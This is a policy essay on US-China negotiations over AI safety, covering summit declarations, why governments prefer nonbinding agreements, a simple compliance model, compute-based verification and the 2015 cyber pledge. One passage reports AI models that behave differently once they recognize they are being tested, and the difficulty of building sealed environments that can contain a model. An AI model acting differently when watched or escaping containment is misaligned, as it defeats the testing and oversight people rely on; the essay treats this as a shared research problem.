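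Xiao sees the same gap from Beijing and adds that much of the expertise is in companies and universities, outside government. She proposes starting small, by designating contact points for AI emergencies in the relevant agencies. Singer wants American officials to work closely with AI developers, partly so that nobody accidentally reveals a company's secrets. Singer concedes that developers have commercial interests. They would probably prefer an exchange of testing methods to a limit on what they can build.

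### What the talks should be for

In 2026 American and Chinese specialists disagreed about what the delegations should try to produce. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, argued for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would take its own safety measures for its own reasons and keep the other informed.

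MacCarthy and Schonander take up a strict version of this idea. Neither side would test a model, adopt a safeguard or hold back development only because the other did, or in exchange for a concession. Experts from government agencies would meet regularly to compare how they assess a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with building biological weapons, and errors that could damage power grids or hospitals.

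One argument for exchange is that it requires little trust. If governments haven't traded concessions, none of them can be cheated, and there is much less need for verification. Sheehan, quoted in a Jewish World Review column, also gives a reason to expect exchange to have some effect. Without a view of the other side, he says, leaders will "assume the worst", namely that the rival is ignoring safety to win the race. A leader who believes this has less reason to accept delays at home.

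Chinese and American laboratories share some technical problems. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Sheehan, at a Washington event, mentioned models that behave differently once they recognize a test and the difficulty of building sealed test environments that can contain a model. A Chinese laboratory that learned a better method from an American one could use it without any agreement between their governments.

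Exchange has limits too, because knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can help someone produce it. Singer would keep two things out of the conversation: the prompts that testers use to make models reveal sensitive data, and specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. The way Americans defend dialogue at home could also give Chinese experts good reason to say very little. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat, defended it as a way to see China's successes and failures and to understand its vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

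Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who advises companies on China, wants the governments to go beyond an exchange and create a "crisis management mechanism" in which they define red lines, meaning conduct that each agrees to treat as unacceptable. MacCarthy and Schonander report that these would cover cyber operations that use AI, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors.

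Xiao makes a similar proposal because a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack, and a government that distrusts its rival may have little time to tell the two apart. Xiao suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities along with the emergency contacts. During an incident, officials could refer to limits both sides had already set instead of arguing over whether the conduct was normal.

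MacCarthy and Schonander reply that red lines are too much to expect from the next phase and could come later, once the two sides have some trust. The disagreement is more about timing than principle. ChinaTalk takes a position between them, proposing a working group that starts with easy exchanges of information and builds up to political cooperation. But a crisis could occur before the two sides develop that trust.

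Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would go furthest, seeking agreements that include some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". McGuire also favours tighter export controls to preserve the American lead, but wants to keep those controls out of the safety talks. Limits are attractive because they could directly change what the two countries build, while an exchange of practices leaves both free to carry on as before.

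Limits are difficult to negotiate because China is currently very unlikely to accept meaningful constraints on catching up with the United States, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article on Trump's approach to the talks. The article adds that even if China did accept them, nobody could verify the agreement, and China would probably not keep it. It recommends changing the conditions that make China unwilling to negotiate in good faith before expecting an effective agreement. Asked at the Washington event whether arms control was a suitable framework, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said no, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need.

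Both camps can cite a Cold War precedent. Before the Beijing summit, MacCarthy pointed out that American and Soviet experts had worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data. This cooperation shows that bitter rivals can have useful technical contacts. But much of it involved verifying compliance with arms control agreements, which makes it an odd model for talks that are supposed to avoid negotiated limits.

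The two governments' September agreement is closest to an exchange. They promised to discuss risks and benefits, and they adopted the communication part of Triolo's mechanism without publishing any red lines. Neither account mentions a capability limit. Almost none of these writers support "chips for safety", in which the United States would ease its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Singer rejects it outright, and MacCarthy and Schonander don't want Washington even to consider it. China's interest in the controls was the main reason the 2024 talks went off course, so American negotiators have in effect ruled out the trade China was most likely to want.

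### How wording decides who signs

A host country or a small group of sponsors writes the first draft of a declaration by many states. They show it to other governments, learn which passages would stop them from signing, and decide whether each passage is worth the loss of a signature. Cutting a passage is often the easiest way to gain signatures, because nobody has to offer anything in return.

The US-led declaration on military AI, for example, lost a promise about nuclear weapons between February and November 2023. The first version, which senior State Department official Bonnie Jenkins presented in The Hague, promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that promise together. According to Breaking Defense, Jenkins said that many governments had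 welcomed the passage but that the subject needed more discussion, so the drafters removed it to keep it from being a "stumbling block".

By then 45 other countries had joined the United States. The total later reached 55 endorsers, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025). Nobody can tell how many of them would have refused the longer version. The sponsors dropped their most specific sentence to attract more endorsers, but China still did not endorse the text.

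The word "informing" in the deleted passage would have covered the analysis and warnings a president receives before a nuclear decision, which the Lima promise leaves out.

The table shows what the two governments did with the main texts. For the two General Assembly resolutions, "yes" means the government co-sponsored the text, since countries don't sign resolutions.

| Text | Date | United States | China |
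|---|---|---|---|
| US-led declaration on military AI | February 2023, revised November 2023 | Yes | No |
| Summit on responsible military AI, The Hague | February 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI (US draft) | March 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| UN resolution on building AI capacity (Chinese draft) | July 2024 | Yes | Yes |
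| Summit on responsible military AI, Seoul | September 2024 | Yes | No |
| Paris AI Action Summit statement | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Summit on responsible military AI, A Coruña | February 2026 | No | No |
| New Delhi AI Impact Summit declaration | February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | November 2026 | No | No |

The United States and China both accepted the Bletchley Declaration, which warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration places few demands on the countries that endorsed it, which agreed to identify risks together and to develop policies that could differ according to national circumstances. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group that included the United States but not China backed a more specific statement on testing new models before and after release. This second text described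 something governments would have to do, and the hosts had offered it to fewer of them.

Governments can also reach agreement by leaving out the difficult subject, as they did in the two UN resolutions of 2024, which cover only non-military AI. The American text is mostly about making AI safe and trustworthy, and the Chinese one is mostly about helping poorer countries use it. China's text also calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, which most readers would connect with American export controls. The United States still co-sponsored it, as China had co-sponsored the American text. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote, so many governments never had to take a position.

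In a reversal of the usual pattern, the United States and Britain refused to endorse a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, while about 60 countries, including China, endorsed it. The American and British reasons differed enough that no single change of wording would obviously have satisfied both governments. The British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The best available explanation for the American refusal is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He warned that too much regulation could paralyse AI development, and Camp and Bachman took his remarks as a sign that the administration might want to move away from multilateral governance.

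A year later in New Delhi, the United States and China joined more than 80 countries in endorsing a declaration based on voluntary cooperation. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI. The United States could endorse the declaration and still reject global governance because the declaration created no governing body.

The summits on responsible military AI offer the best comparison because their subject stayed the same while the texts became more concrete. In 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action in The Hague. In Seoul the next year, governments produced a longer "blueprint" with a passage on human control of nuclear weapons, much like the one the United States had cut from its own declaration. The United States endorsed the blueprint, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in 2026, only 35 of the 85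 countries present endorsed the text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

Concrete wording probably drives the great powers away. But the American government also changed between Seoul and A Coruña, and the new one was more hostile to international rules on AI in general. Three summits are too few to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the change in government.

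Who wrote a text also seems to matter. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense that China rejected the US-led military declaration because its diplomacy aims to counterbalance American efforts to set standards. He added that China often resists the word "responsible", which it considers politically charged and without objective meaning. The word can't be the whole reason, because China endorsed the call to action on "responsible" military AI in The Hague in February 2023, the same week the United States presented its own declaration there.

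China sometimes accepts a text that Washington promotes. In September 2026 it signed the Carolina Principles at a G20 meeting in the United States, which Chen describes as an agreement to discourage regulation aimed specifically at AI. China has issued many AI regulations itself, so either it reads the principles loosely or it accepted awkward wording as a friendly gesture before Xi's visit.

Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China had agreed on an incident channel with each other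 six weeks earlier, so they can't object to every kind of alert. They may prefer to choose who receives their alerts, but this is a guess, because neither government has published a detailed reason for staying out.

Governments can also avoid arguing over wording by writing separate texts for separate groups. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a pro-growth joint statement on AI opportunity. A few weeks later 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization, as Tanner and colleagues describe. The United States and China each got their signatures without giving up much, but neither country's text commits the other to anything.

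### Autonomous weapons: drafting first, legal force later

Most of the texts above were plainly nonbinding from the start. UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, have been stuck for more than a decade on whether an agreement should be binding. The expert group in Geneva works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. Activist groups and many governments want a binding ban or binding limits, while the United States has preferred voluntary norms.

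In 2023 supporters of new rules went to the General Assembly in New York, where one country can't block a majority. Their resolution only asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report, because a call for an immediate ban would have failed. It passed by 164 votes to 5, with the United States in favour, Russia against and China among eight abstentions, according to Breaking Defense.

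China says it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but it counts a weapon as autonomous only if it operates without any human oversight and nobody can switch it off once it starts. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China could sign a ban on those terms and keep almost everything it might build. Any treaty would therefore need an agreed definition of autonomous weapons for its prohibitions to have much effect.

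On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draw up a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments left open whether the text will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

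That omission allowed negotiations to begin, because countries that want a treaty and countries that oppose one can both take part without giving up their position. It will also make drafting harder, because a government may accept a strict definition or a broad prohibition in a political declaration but fight the same words in a treaty, and its negotiators don't yet know which of the two they are writing.

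## Why governments avoid binding commitments on AI

Governments often spend months negotiating a text and then agree that none of them has a legal duty to follow it. This is harder to explain than a government refusing to make a promise it dislikes. Large companies seldom leave an important deal unenforceable. Guzman and Meyer (2010) remark in *International Soft Law* that it would be surprising to see General Motors sign an unenforceable agreement with its major suppliers.

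Governments choose more than an agreement's legal form. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2005) distinguishes form from substance, meaning how much the agreement demands, and from structure, meaning the arrangements for monitoring the parties and responding to breaches. A treaty can be binding and still demand little. The 2002 Moscow Treaty legally committed the United States and Russia to reduce their nuclear arsenals, but the White House described it as codifying cuts the two presidents had already announced.

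The United States and China might have no AI treaty because they dislike legal obligations, or because they dislike what a serious treaty would require them to do. Theories of legal form mostly address the first reason, but the two governments' statements about AI point more to the second.

### Speed, secrecy and ratification

A treaty conventionally signals that a government is serious and doesn't expect to change its mind, because it stakes the country's reputation. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that governments choose informal agreements to avoid sending that signal, to avoid ratification, to reach a deal quickly and quietly, and to stay free to revise or abandon it later.

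Speed is the simplest of these advantages. Fairly junior officials who know a subject can often conclude a nonbinding text by themselves. In the United States, a binding text must go through the State Department's Circular 175 procedure, in which other agencies comment on the draft. Guzman and Meyer doubt that this burden alone determines whether an agreement is binding when much is at stake. But it could easily matter when officials have four days between a negotiation and a summit, as they did in September 2026.

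Oral agreements are the fastest to make but the least reliable. It is hard to tell whether the whole government supports an oral promise, and officials can make mistakes when they later turn it into written orders. Lipson's main concern is that either side can easily deny the bargain or describe it in terms more favorable to itself. Bessent's three versions of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about military decisions show how this can happen even without bad faith.

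Secrecy can backfire too. After the Second World War, West European governments agreed to help the United States restrict exports to the Soviet bloc, but they wanted their help kept quiet because the embargo was unpopular at home. The State Department tried to reassure Congress that they were cooperating, but Congress didn't believe it and passed a law to cut off aid to European countries that failed to join the embargo.

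The difficulty of ratification is a weaker explanation than it seems, though it is the most common one. An American president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, and Guzman and Meyer point out that most other governments face even fewer obstacles. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, but it does not defy the party leadership, so ratification would not stop Xi if he wanted a binding AI agreement.

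The obstacle is more serious for an American president who wants a deep agreement. Limits on what private companies may build would probably need new legislation, so Congress would have a say whatever the agreement was called. A shallow agreement, such as a promise to open a hotline, would face no such obstacle, yet the two governments have left even that nonbinding.

Domestic politics can also push governments toward binding agreements. Raustiala has argued that campaigners usually demand them because they expect binding agreements to change more behaviour and give the public more opportunities to influence policy. The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons fits this argument well. Guzman and Meyer are less sure that campaigners are right to insist, since a government that gets the legal form it wants should be willing to concede something on substance, and a nonbinding text could therefore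 achieve more than the treaty it replaced.

That exchange is hard to find in agreements on AI. The American declaration on military AI was nonbinding from the start, but its sponsors still removed the sentence on nuclear weapons.

### Revising the rules, and leaving them

AI changes quickly, so a rule that makes sense this year may be useless or harmful in three. This is perhaps the best public argument for nonbinding texts on AI. Guzman and Meyer think a nonbinding text makes it easier for one country to break the old rule openly and invite the others to follow. The usual version of the argument, that nonbinding rules are easier to renegotiate, is slightly wrong. If changing a rule requires everyone's consent, the change is about equally hard to negotiate whether or not the rule is law.

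One example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members (45 countries at the time) coordinate nuclear exports through nonbinding guidelines. The guidelines ruled out civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a nuclear deal with India anyway, and Congress changed American law to allow it. Other members objected strongly, but in September 2008 the group agreed to allow the trade.

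Guzman and Meyer expect governments to choose nonbinding rules under three conditions: they are unsure whether today's rules will suit future circumstances, they doubt that they could renegotiate them, and one country or a small like-minded group can lead everyone to a new rule. AI easily meets the first two conditions. It doesn't meet the third between the United States and China, because neither follows the other's lead. When Trump renamed the technology "super intelligence", he was proposing a small unilateral amendment, but Xinhua kept writing "AI". Disagreeing over a name does little harm, but if each side reinterpreted "incident" or "human control" to suit itself, there might soon be no common rule left.

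Nonbinding agreements are easy to revise, but they are also easy to leave. A government can abandon one without formally withdrawing from a treaty, and some scholars think cautious governments prefer such agreements for that reason. Guzman and Meyer reply that the other side can leave just as easily. If the United States fears a Chinese breach more than it values its own freedom to leave, a nonbinding agreement increases its risk.

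Informal agreements also suit rivals because they make poor precedents. They are weaker evidence of settled state practice than formal ones, so governments can cooperate on one problem without conceding anything about the next. Lipson notes that long-time adversaries often begin cooperating this way. The United States, for example, can set up an incident channel with China without accepting that other countries may supervise American AI in general, a principle the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected.

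### What a broken promise costs

The theory that best explains why states choose binding or nonbinding agreements starts with what happens when a party breaks one. In an ordinary contract case, a court orders the party that broke the contract to pay damages. The other party gains what the first loses, so the penalty causes no net loss.

Penalties for breaking international agreements mostly destroy value. Guzman and Meyer group them as reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. If one side stops performing, the other may stop too, and may also retaliate, for example with tariffs that hurt both economies. A country with a reputation for breaking its word will get less in return for its next promise, but its victim gains nothing from that loss. States put up more of this "reputational collateral" when they sign a treaty than when they sign a nonbinding text, which makes a breach less likely but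 more damaging. Governments may therefore prefer a nonbinding text when they think a breach is likely under either form.

A small model makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose a government keeps its promise if

p × (L + R) ≥ G

where p is the chance that the other side detects a breach, L is the value of the cooperation the government would then lose, R is the cost to its reputation, and G is what it gains from the breach. Let G be 4 and L be 6, and let R be 1 for a nonbinding promise and 3 for a binding one. These numbers are invented.

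The government keeps a nonbinding promise if p is at least 4/7 (about 0.57) and a binding one if p is at least 4/9 (about 0.44). Making the promise binding therefore changes what the government does only when p is between these two values.

Below the band, a treaty makes things slightly worse. At p = 0.3, the expected penalty for a breach is 2.1 without a treaty and 2.7 with one. Both are less than 4, so the government cheats either way, and the treaty adds 0.6 of expected damage that benefits nobody.

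A simple example suggests that fear of the losses from a breach is a good reason to avoid a treaty only when the parties are quite pessimistic, though the result depends heavily on the invented numbers. Suppose the victim of a breach loses 5. At p = 0.5, inside the band, a government with a nonbinding promise would cheat and gain 0.5 after the expected penalty (4 minus 3.5), so the two countries together would lose 4.5. A treaty would prevent this breach. If p could turn out to be either 0.5 or 0.3, the nonbinding form is better only if 0.3 is more than 7.5 times as likely, since 4.5 divided by 0.6 is 7.5.

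The reason for governments' pessimism also matters. If breaches are almost impossible to detect, say p = 0.05, the treaty adds only 0.1 to the expected damage, because an unseen breach does little harm to a government's reputation. The theory is stronger when breaches are easy to detect but very tempting. If the gain from cheating (G) is 10 and p is 0.9, a government would cheat under either form of agreement, and the treaty would add 1.8. A government that thinks AI might one day decide a war may expect to be in this position, and would be sensible not to stake its reputation on holding back.

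The other quantities in the model can matter much more than legal form:

| Case | Detection needed to keep a nonbinding promise | Detection needed to keep a binding promise |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Lost cooperation worth twice as much (L = 12) | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Gain from breach twice as large (G = 8) | Impossible, even if detection is certain | 0.89 |

Making the relationship between states more valuable does more to secure compliance than having them sign and ratify an agreement. If breaking the agreement becomes more tempting, a nonbinding promise can fail completely, and a binding one can fail almost completely.

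The model assumes that the parties can't change how well violations are detected, although treaties provide for inspectors and dispute procedures more often than nonbinding agreements do. Opinio Juris' *Why Isn't There More Soft Law?* (2008), a blog post in which Guzman replies to Raustiala, notes that nonbinding agreements almost never include dispute procedures. If making an agreement binding improves detection, the model understates the treaty's effect.

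The calculation also leaves out false accusations. If the other side wrongly detects a breach 10% of the time, a state that complies can still be accused, and the two thresholds rise to 0.67 and 0.54. This could be a serious problem for AI, where it may be hard to tell a malfunction from an attack, or a state operation from a crime.

Guzman and Meyer acknowledge that scholars also disagree about whether a country has one reputation or several, and whether a new government inherits the old one's. China might trust American promises on AI just as much after the United States broke a fisheries agreement, but much less if it expected the next president to ignore them.

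Finally, the model leaves out officials who follow a treaty simply because it is the law, and ministry lawyers who tell the minister to stop violating it. These people could make a binding promise effective even when nobody outside the government would notice a breach.

### Shallow promises and easy compliance

In the early 1990s, a more optimistic group of scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, observed that countries mostly comply with treaties even though punishment plays little part. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous texts, weak administrations and events outside a government's control. They recommended consultation, technical help and openness rather than sanctions.

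Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept most of these findings but reject the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75%, but its orchestras make no more mistakes than the other district's, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals switched to easier music.

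Governments also choose which agreements to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Existing agreements therefore tend to be ones they find easy to keep, and a good record of compliance with them is weak evidence of what governments would do if they promised something difficult.

Downs and his colleagues back this up with a model of two countries that would each charge 100% tariffs without a treaty. As the promised cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if each side expects cheating to be punished for two periods. Even a threat to end cooperation forever can't support a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5%, but in general deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

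If an AI treaty is binding but weakly enforced, governments might just promise less than they would in a nonbinding agreement. Contrary to the usual argument, such a treaty would not necessarily produce deeper cooperation. The UN resolutions and summit declarations that both powers have accepted seem to contain mostly commitments that are easy to keep.

Verdier's *The dilemma of informal governance* models informal agreements as not self-enforcing and as giving the parties little information about each other. In the model, these agreements can still last if the temptation to cheat is mild and the parties have alternatives to the deal. Limits on the most capable AI systems are poorly suited to informal agreements because the temptation to cheat would not be mild.

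In his reply to Raustiala, Guzman notes that governments can strengthen a vague nonbinding text by making its promises more specific or by turning the same vague words into a treaty. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was a vague treaty, and Guzman infers that governments sometimes find it easier to commit themselves through a treaty than through specific promises. He admits that he can't explain why. The United States and China have so far avoided both specific promises and treaties on AI.

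### Inspection can reveal too much

If deep agreements need a good chance of detecting breaches, inspection is the obvious way to provide it. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that most arms control fails because of problems with inspection. Inspectors have to see enough to be confident that a country isn't cheating, but what they see may also help its enemies attack it. Sometimes no level of access is both enough to verify compliance and safe for the inspected country, so two countries don't reach an agreement that would leave both better off, even if neither intends to cheat.

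The argument has been tested on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. These rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, UN inspectors needed access to sensitive sites to look for banned weapons, but American intelligence used the inspection system to listen in on the security forces that protected Saddam Hussein, so Iraq had a reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not it was hiding weapons.

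Several features of AI make it harder to verify compliance without exposing secrets. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build them, but the valuable part of an AI model is a file of numerical weights, which anyone with access could copy. The training methods are also worth stealing, and an inspector who understood them well enough to judge a model's abilities might learn the developer's most useful secrets. The same data centre may also serve hospitals, banks and an intelligence agency.

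Commitments on military systems are the hardest to verify. To check that a person really controls a targeting system, an inspector would want to know what the software recommends, how long the operator has to respond and how often the operator overrules it. An enemy would want the same information, and the owner could change the software the day after the inspection.

The conflict is much less severe for promises about meetings and hotlines, because each side can see whether the other turns up or answers. In the September 2026 agreement, the two governments promised things they could check without letting each other inspect anything. This probably explains more about the agreement's content than any theory of legal form.

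### The reasons governments give

Trump has said that he wants to leave AI "exactly where it is". If he means this literally, he objects to limits of any kind, and replacing a treaty with a nonbinding declaration would not satisfy him. He also rejected global regulation at Shenzhen, but he said there that some joint guardrails were needed, which is harder to reconcile with this position. He may want guardrails that do not restrict American companies.

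President Trump doesn't seem to object to enforcing international law as such. At the UN in September 2025, he proposed using AI to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention, a binding treaty that has never had an inspection system. The United States gave up its biological weapons decades ago, so stricter enforcement would require it to give up fairly little. Binding commitments on AI could constrain it in a field where it believes it is ahead.

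For years, American diplomats argued at UN talks on autonomous weapons that a treaty would be premature, and in December 2021 they proposed a nonbinding code of conduct instead. Flexibility is reasonable when nobody knows what the weapons will be able to do, but a treaty could also allow for it through regular reviews or a withdrawal clause. The argument against a treaty also suits the United States because it has a large programme to develop these weapons.

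China's stated objections are mostly about fairness. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, technological monopolies, and unilateral coercive measures. The last phrase plainly includes American export controls. Given those controls, a Chinese official can reasonably ask whether an American safety proposal is meant to prevent accidents or to keep China behind. A cap on the size of training runs, for example, would look neutral but would help whichever country had already trained the largest models.

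China has long made the same complaint about nuclear weapons. In August 2025 its foreign ministry said it was neither reasonable nor realistic to expect China to join disarmament talks with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are far larger. A country that is catching up has good reason to reject any agreement that would keep it behind, and it would still suspect a nonbinding agreement of doing so.

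This does not mean that China opposes treaties in principle. It says it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, though it defines them narrowly. The United States and China have each been willing to consider strict rules that would constrain them little, as Downs and his colleagues would expect.

### Private companies hold the technology

Treaties bind states, but companies own most of the leading AI systems. When a company's actions breach a treaty, the company gains while its government's reputation suffers. The government may not know what the company is doing, so breaches can be hard to detect for that government as well as for other states.

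The United States would have particular trouble keeping a binding commitment because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can't block a model's release. China has more power over its companies, but it can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Each government might hesitate to accept a legal duty that someone else's decision could cause it to violate.

A treaty can cover a privately owned industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had the support of the American chemical industry. Under the convention, international inspectors visit private chemical plants according to detailed rules, and an annex covers the protection of confidential information. Every party must use domestic law to apply the convention's prohibitions to people and companies on its territory.

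AI is a harder case for a binding agreement than chemical weapons were. Chemical companies made almost all of their money from products that the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed, so the ban cost them little. An AI developer's most valuable product may be the system that a safety agreement would delay. Rules on testing or incident reporting would be closer to the chemical precedent than a limit on capabilities would.

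### Should safety be tied to chips?

American negotiators have so far refused to ease the chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Such an exchange seems natural, though, and the model supports it. A continuing supply of chips would raise L, the value of the cooperation that China would lose by cheating, which does more to support a promise than making it binding.

If the United States supplied chips to China in exchange for safety commitments, it couldn't easily take them back once they were in Chinese data centres, so it could only threaten to withhold future deliveries. China would want as many chips as possible early on, and the threat would weaken each year as China's own chip industry grew. Washington would also find it very hard to check whether China was following the safety terms, while the chips it supplied would be easy to count. If China kept the chips and secretly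 ignored the terms, the agreement would have increased the danger it was meant to reduce.

Linkage would also expose safety talks to every quarrel about trade, as happened in Geneva in 2024 even without a formal link.

Washington's refusal to bargain over its chip export controls is less convincing because it has been willing to relax them for economic gain. In July 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the decision to a deal over rare earth magnets. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that Washington will trade chips for minerals and money but not for safety. One defence is that minerals and money are easy to verify, but this does not support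 the claim that the controls are purely a matter of national security.

### A pact without trust

The model does not include trust between governments. A government that expects the worst of its rival can still sign an agreement if it would probably detect a breach in time to respond and the rival has enough to lose. People often cite mistrust between the United States and China as the reason the two can't make a serious AI agreement, but on this view mistrust is a reason to invest in verification without waiting for relations to improve.

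The most developed proposals for verification focus on computing power, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips that use a lot of electricity and come from a few suppliers. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out one method. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model during training, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. An inspector could then check the snapshots against the record, and separately track where the chips went so that nobody could hide a large stock of them.

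*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines six largely independent ways to detect breaches, so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. One relies on security features built into the chips, and two on separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. If three independent methods each had only a 30% chance of catching a breach, together they would catch it about 66% of the time, which is above both thresholds in the original model.

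Monitoring devices are also the most promising answer to Coe and Vaynman. A device might report only whether a data centre had followed a rule, without revealing the model. If that worked, inspection could be useful without exposing a country's secrets.

Verification of compliance with AI agreements was still mostly a research programme in 2025. Baker and colleagues warned that some of the technology had yet to be built or tested against determined opponents. Their proposals cover only development and deployment that use thousands of high-end chips, so a small system or a copy of an existing model could escape notice.

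Using hardware to verify an agreement also requires some trust in the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials may suspect that a security feature American officials find reassuring is spyware, particularly if an American company designed it. Both countries would need to be able to take a verification device apart and examine it, which would also help anyone who wanted to defeat it.

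These methods are rather poorly suited to checking the promises the two governments have made. They could help check a limit on AI training, which neither government has offered, but they could not show whether an officer had time to question a computer's advice before approving an attack.

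## Earlier nonbinding pledges between rival powers

Before AI, rival governments made each other nonbinding promises about hacking, nuclear weapons and the conduct of warships. Large changes in behaviour followed some of these promises, but that alone is poor evidence that the promises caused them, because governments often make such promises when something else, such as a threat of sanctions or the collapse of an empire, is already pushing them to change.

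### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its companies (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2015). China Daily (2015) printed nearly the same sentence the next day in its list of the visit's results. The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with hacking investigations. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how well they did so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

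The promise did not cover spying on governments and armies, which neither country offered to give up, and it covered theft by private hackers only if a government knowingly supported them. Obama said that the United States already did not hack for commercial gain, and if that was true, the promise required only China to change.

American companies could detect break-ins on their own networks without China's help. Security firms trace an intrusion from clues such as the hackers' tools, their working hours and the language settings in their software. But proving a breach of the promise also required showing that the hackers took something, that they meant it to help a company compete, and that the Chinese government knew. The purpose of a theft could be unclear, since stolen navigation software, for example, could be useful to both an air force and an aircraft manufacturer.

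The main evidence on what happened next is FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye, an American security company, reviewed 72 hacking groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 cases between early 2013 and May 2016 in which these groups broke into a victim's network, 182 of them at American organizations and 80 in other countries.

FireEye's count of intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% in two years and reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word.

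The order of events makes it hard to give the pledge most of the credit:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | Mandiant, a company FireEye later bought, blames a unit of the Chinese military for years of theft from companies |
| February 2014 | Xi takes charge of a new central group on internet security |
| May 2014 | The United States charges five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking |
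| Mid-2014 | Intrusions begin to fall |
| April 2015 | Obama authorizes sanctions against foreign hackers |
| August–September 2015 | American newspapers report that sanctions on Chinese companies are in preparation |
| 25 September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the pledge |
| 31 December 2015 | China moves its military hackers into a new Strategic Support Force |

Intrusions had been falling for more than a year when the two presidents met, so the pledge can't have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and suspected that China had arranged it to avoid bad publicity during the summit.

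American pressure fits the dates better. In May 2014 the United States brought its first charges against foreign officials for commercial hacking, and the fall began within weeks or months. A week before Xi arrived, Obama told business leaders that he was preparing measures that would put "significant strains" on the relationship. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, named the threat of sanctions as one of several causes that "all contributed to a positive result", according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US*. Obama kept up the threat after the pledge, saying at the press conference, "The question now is, are words followed by actions?", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*.

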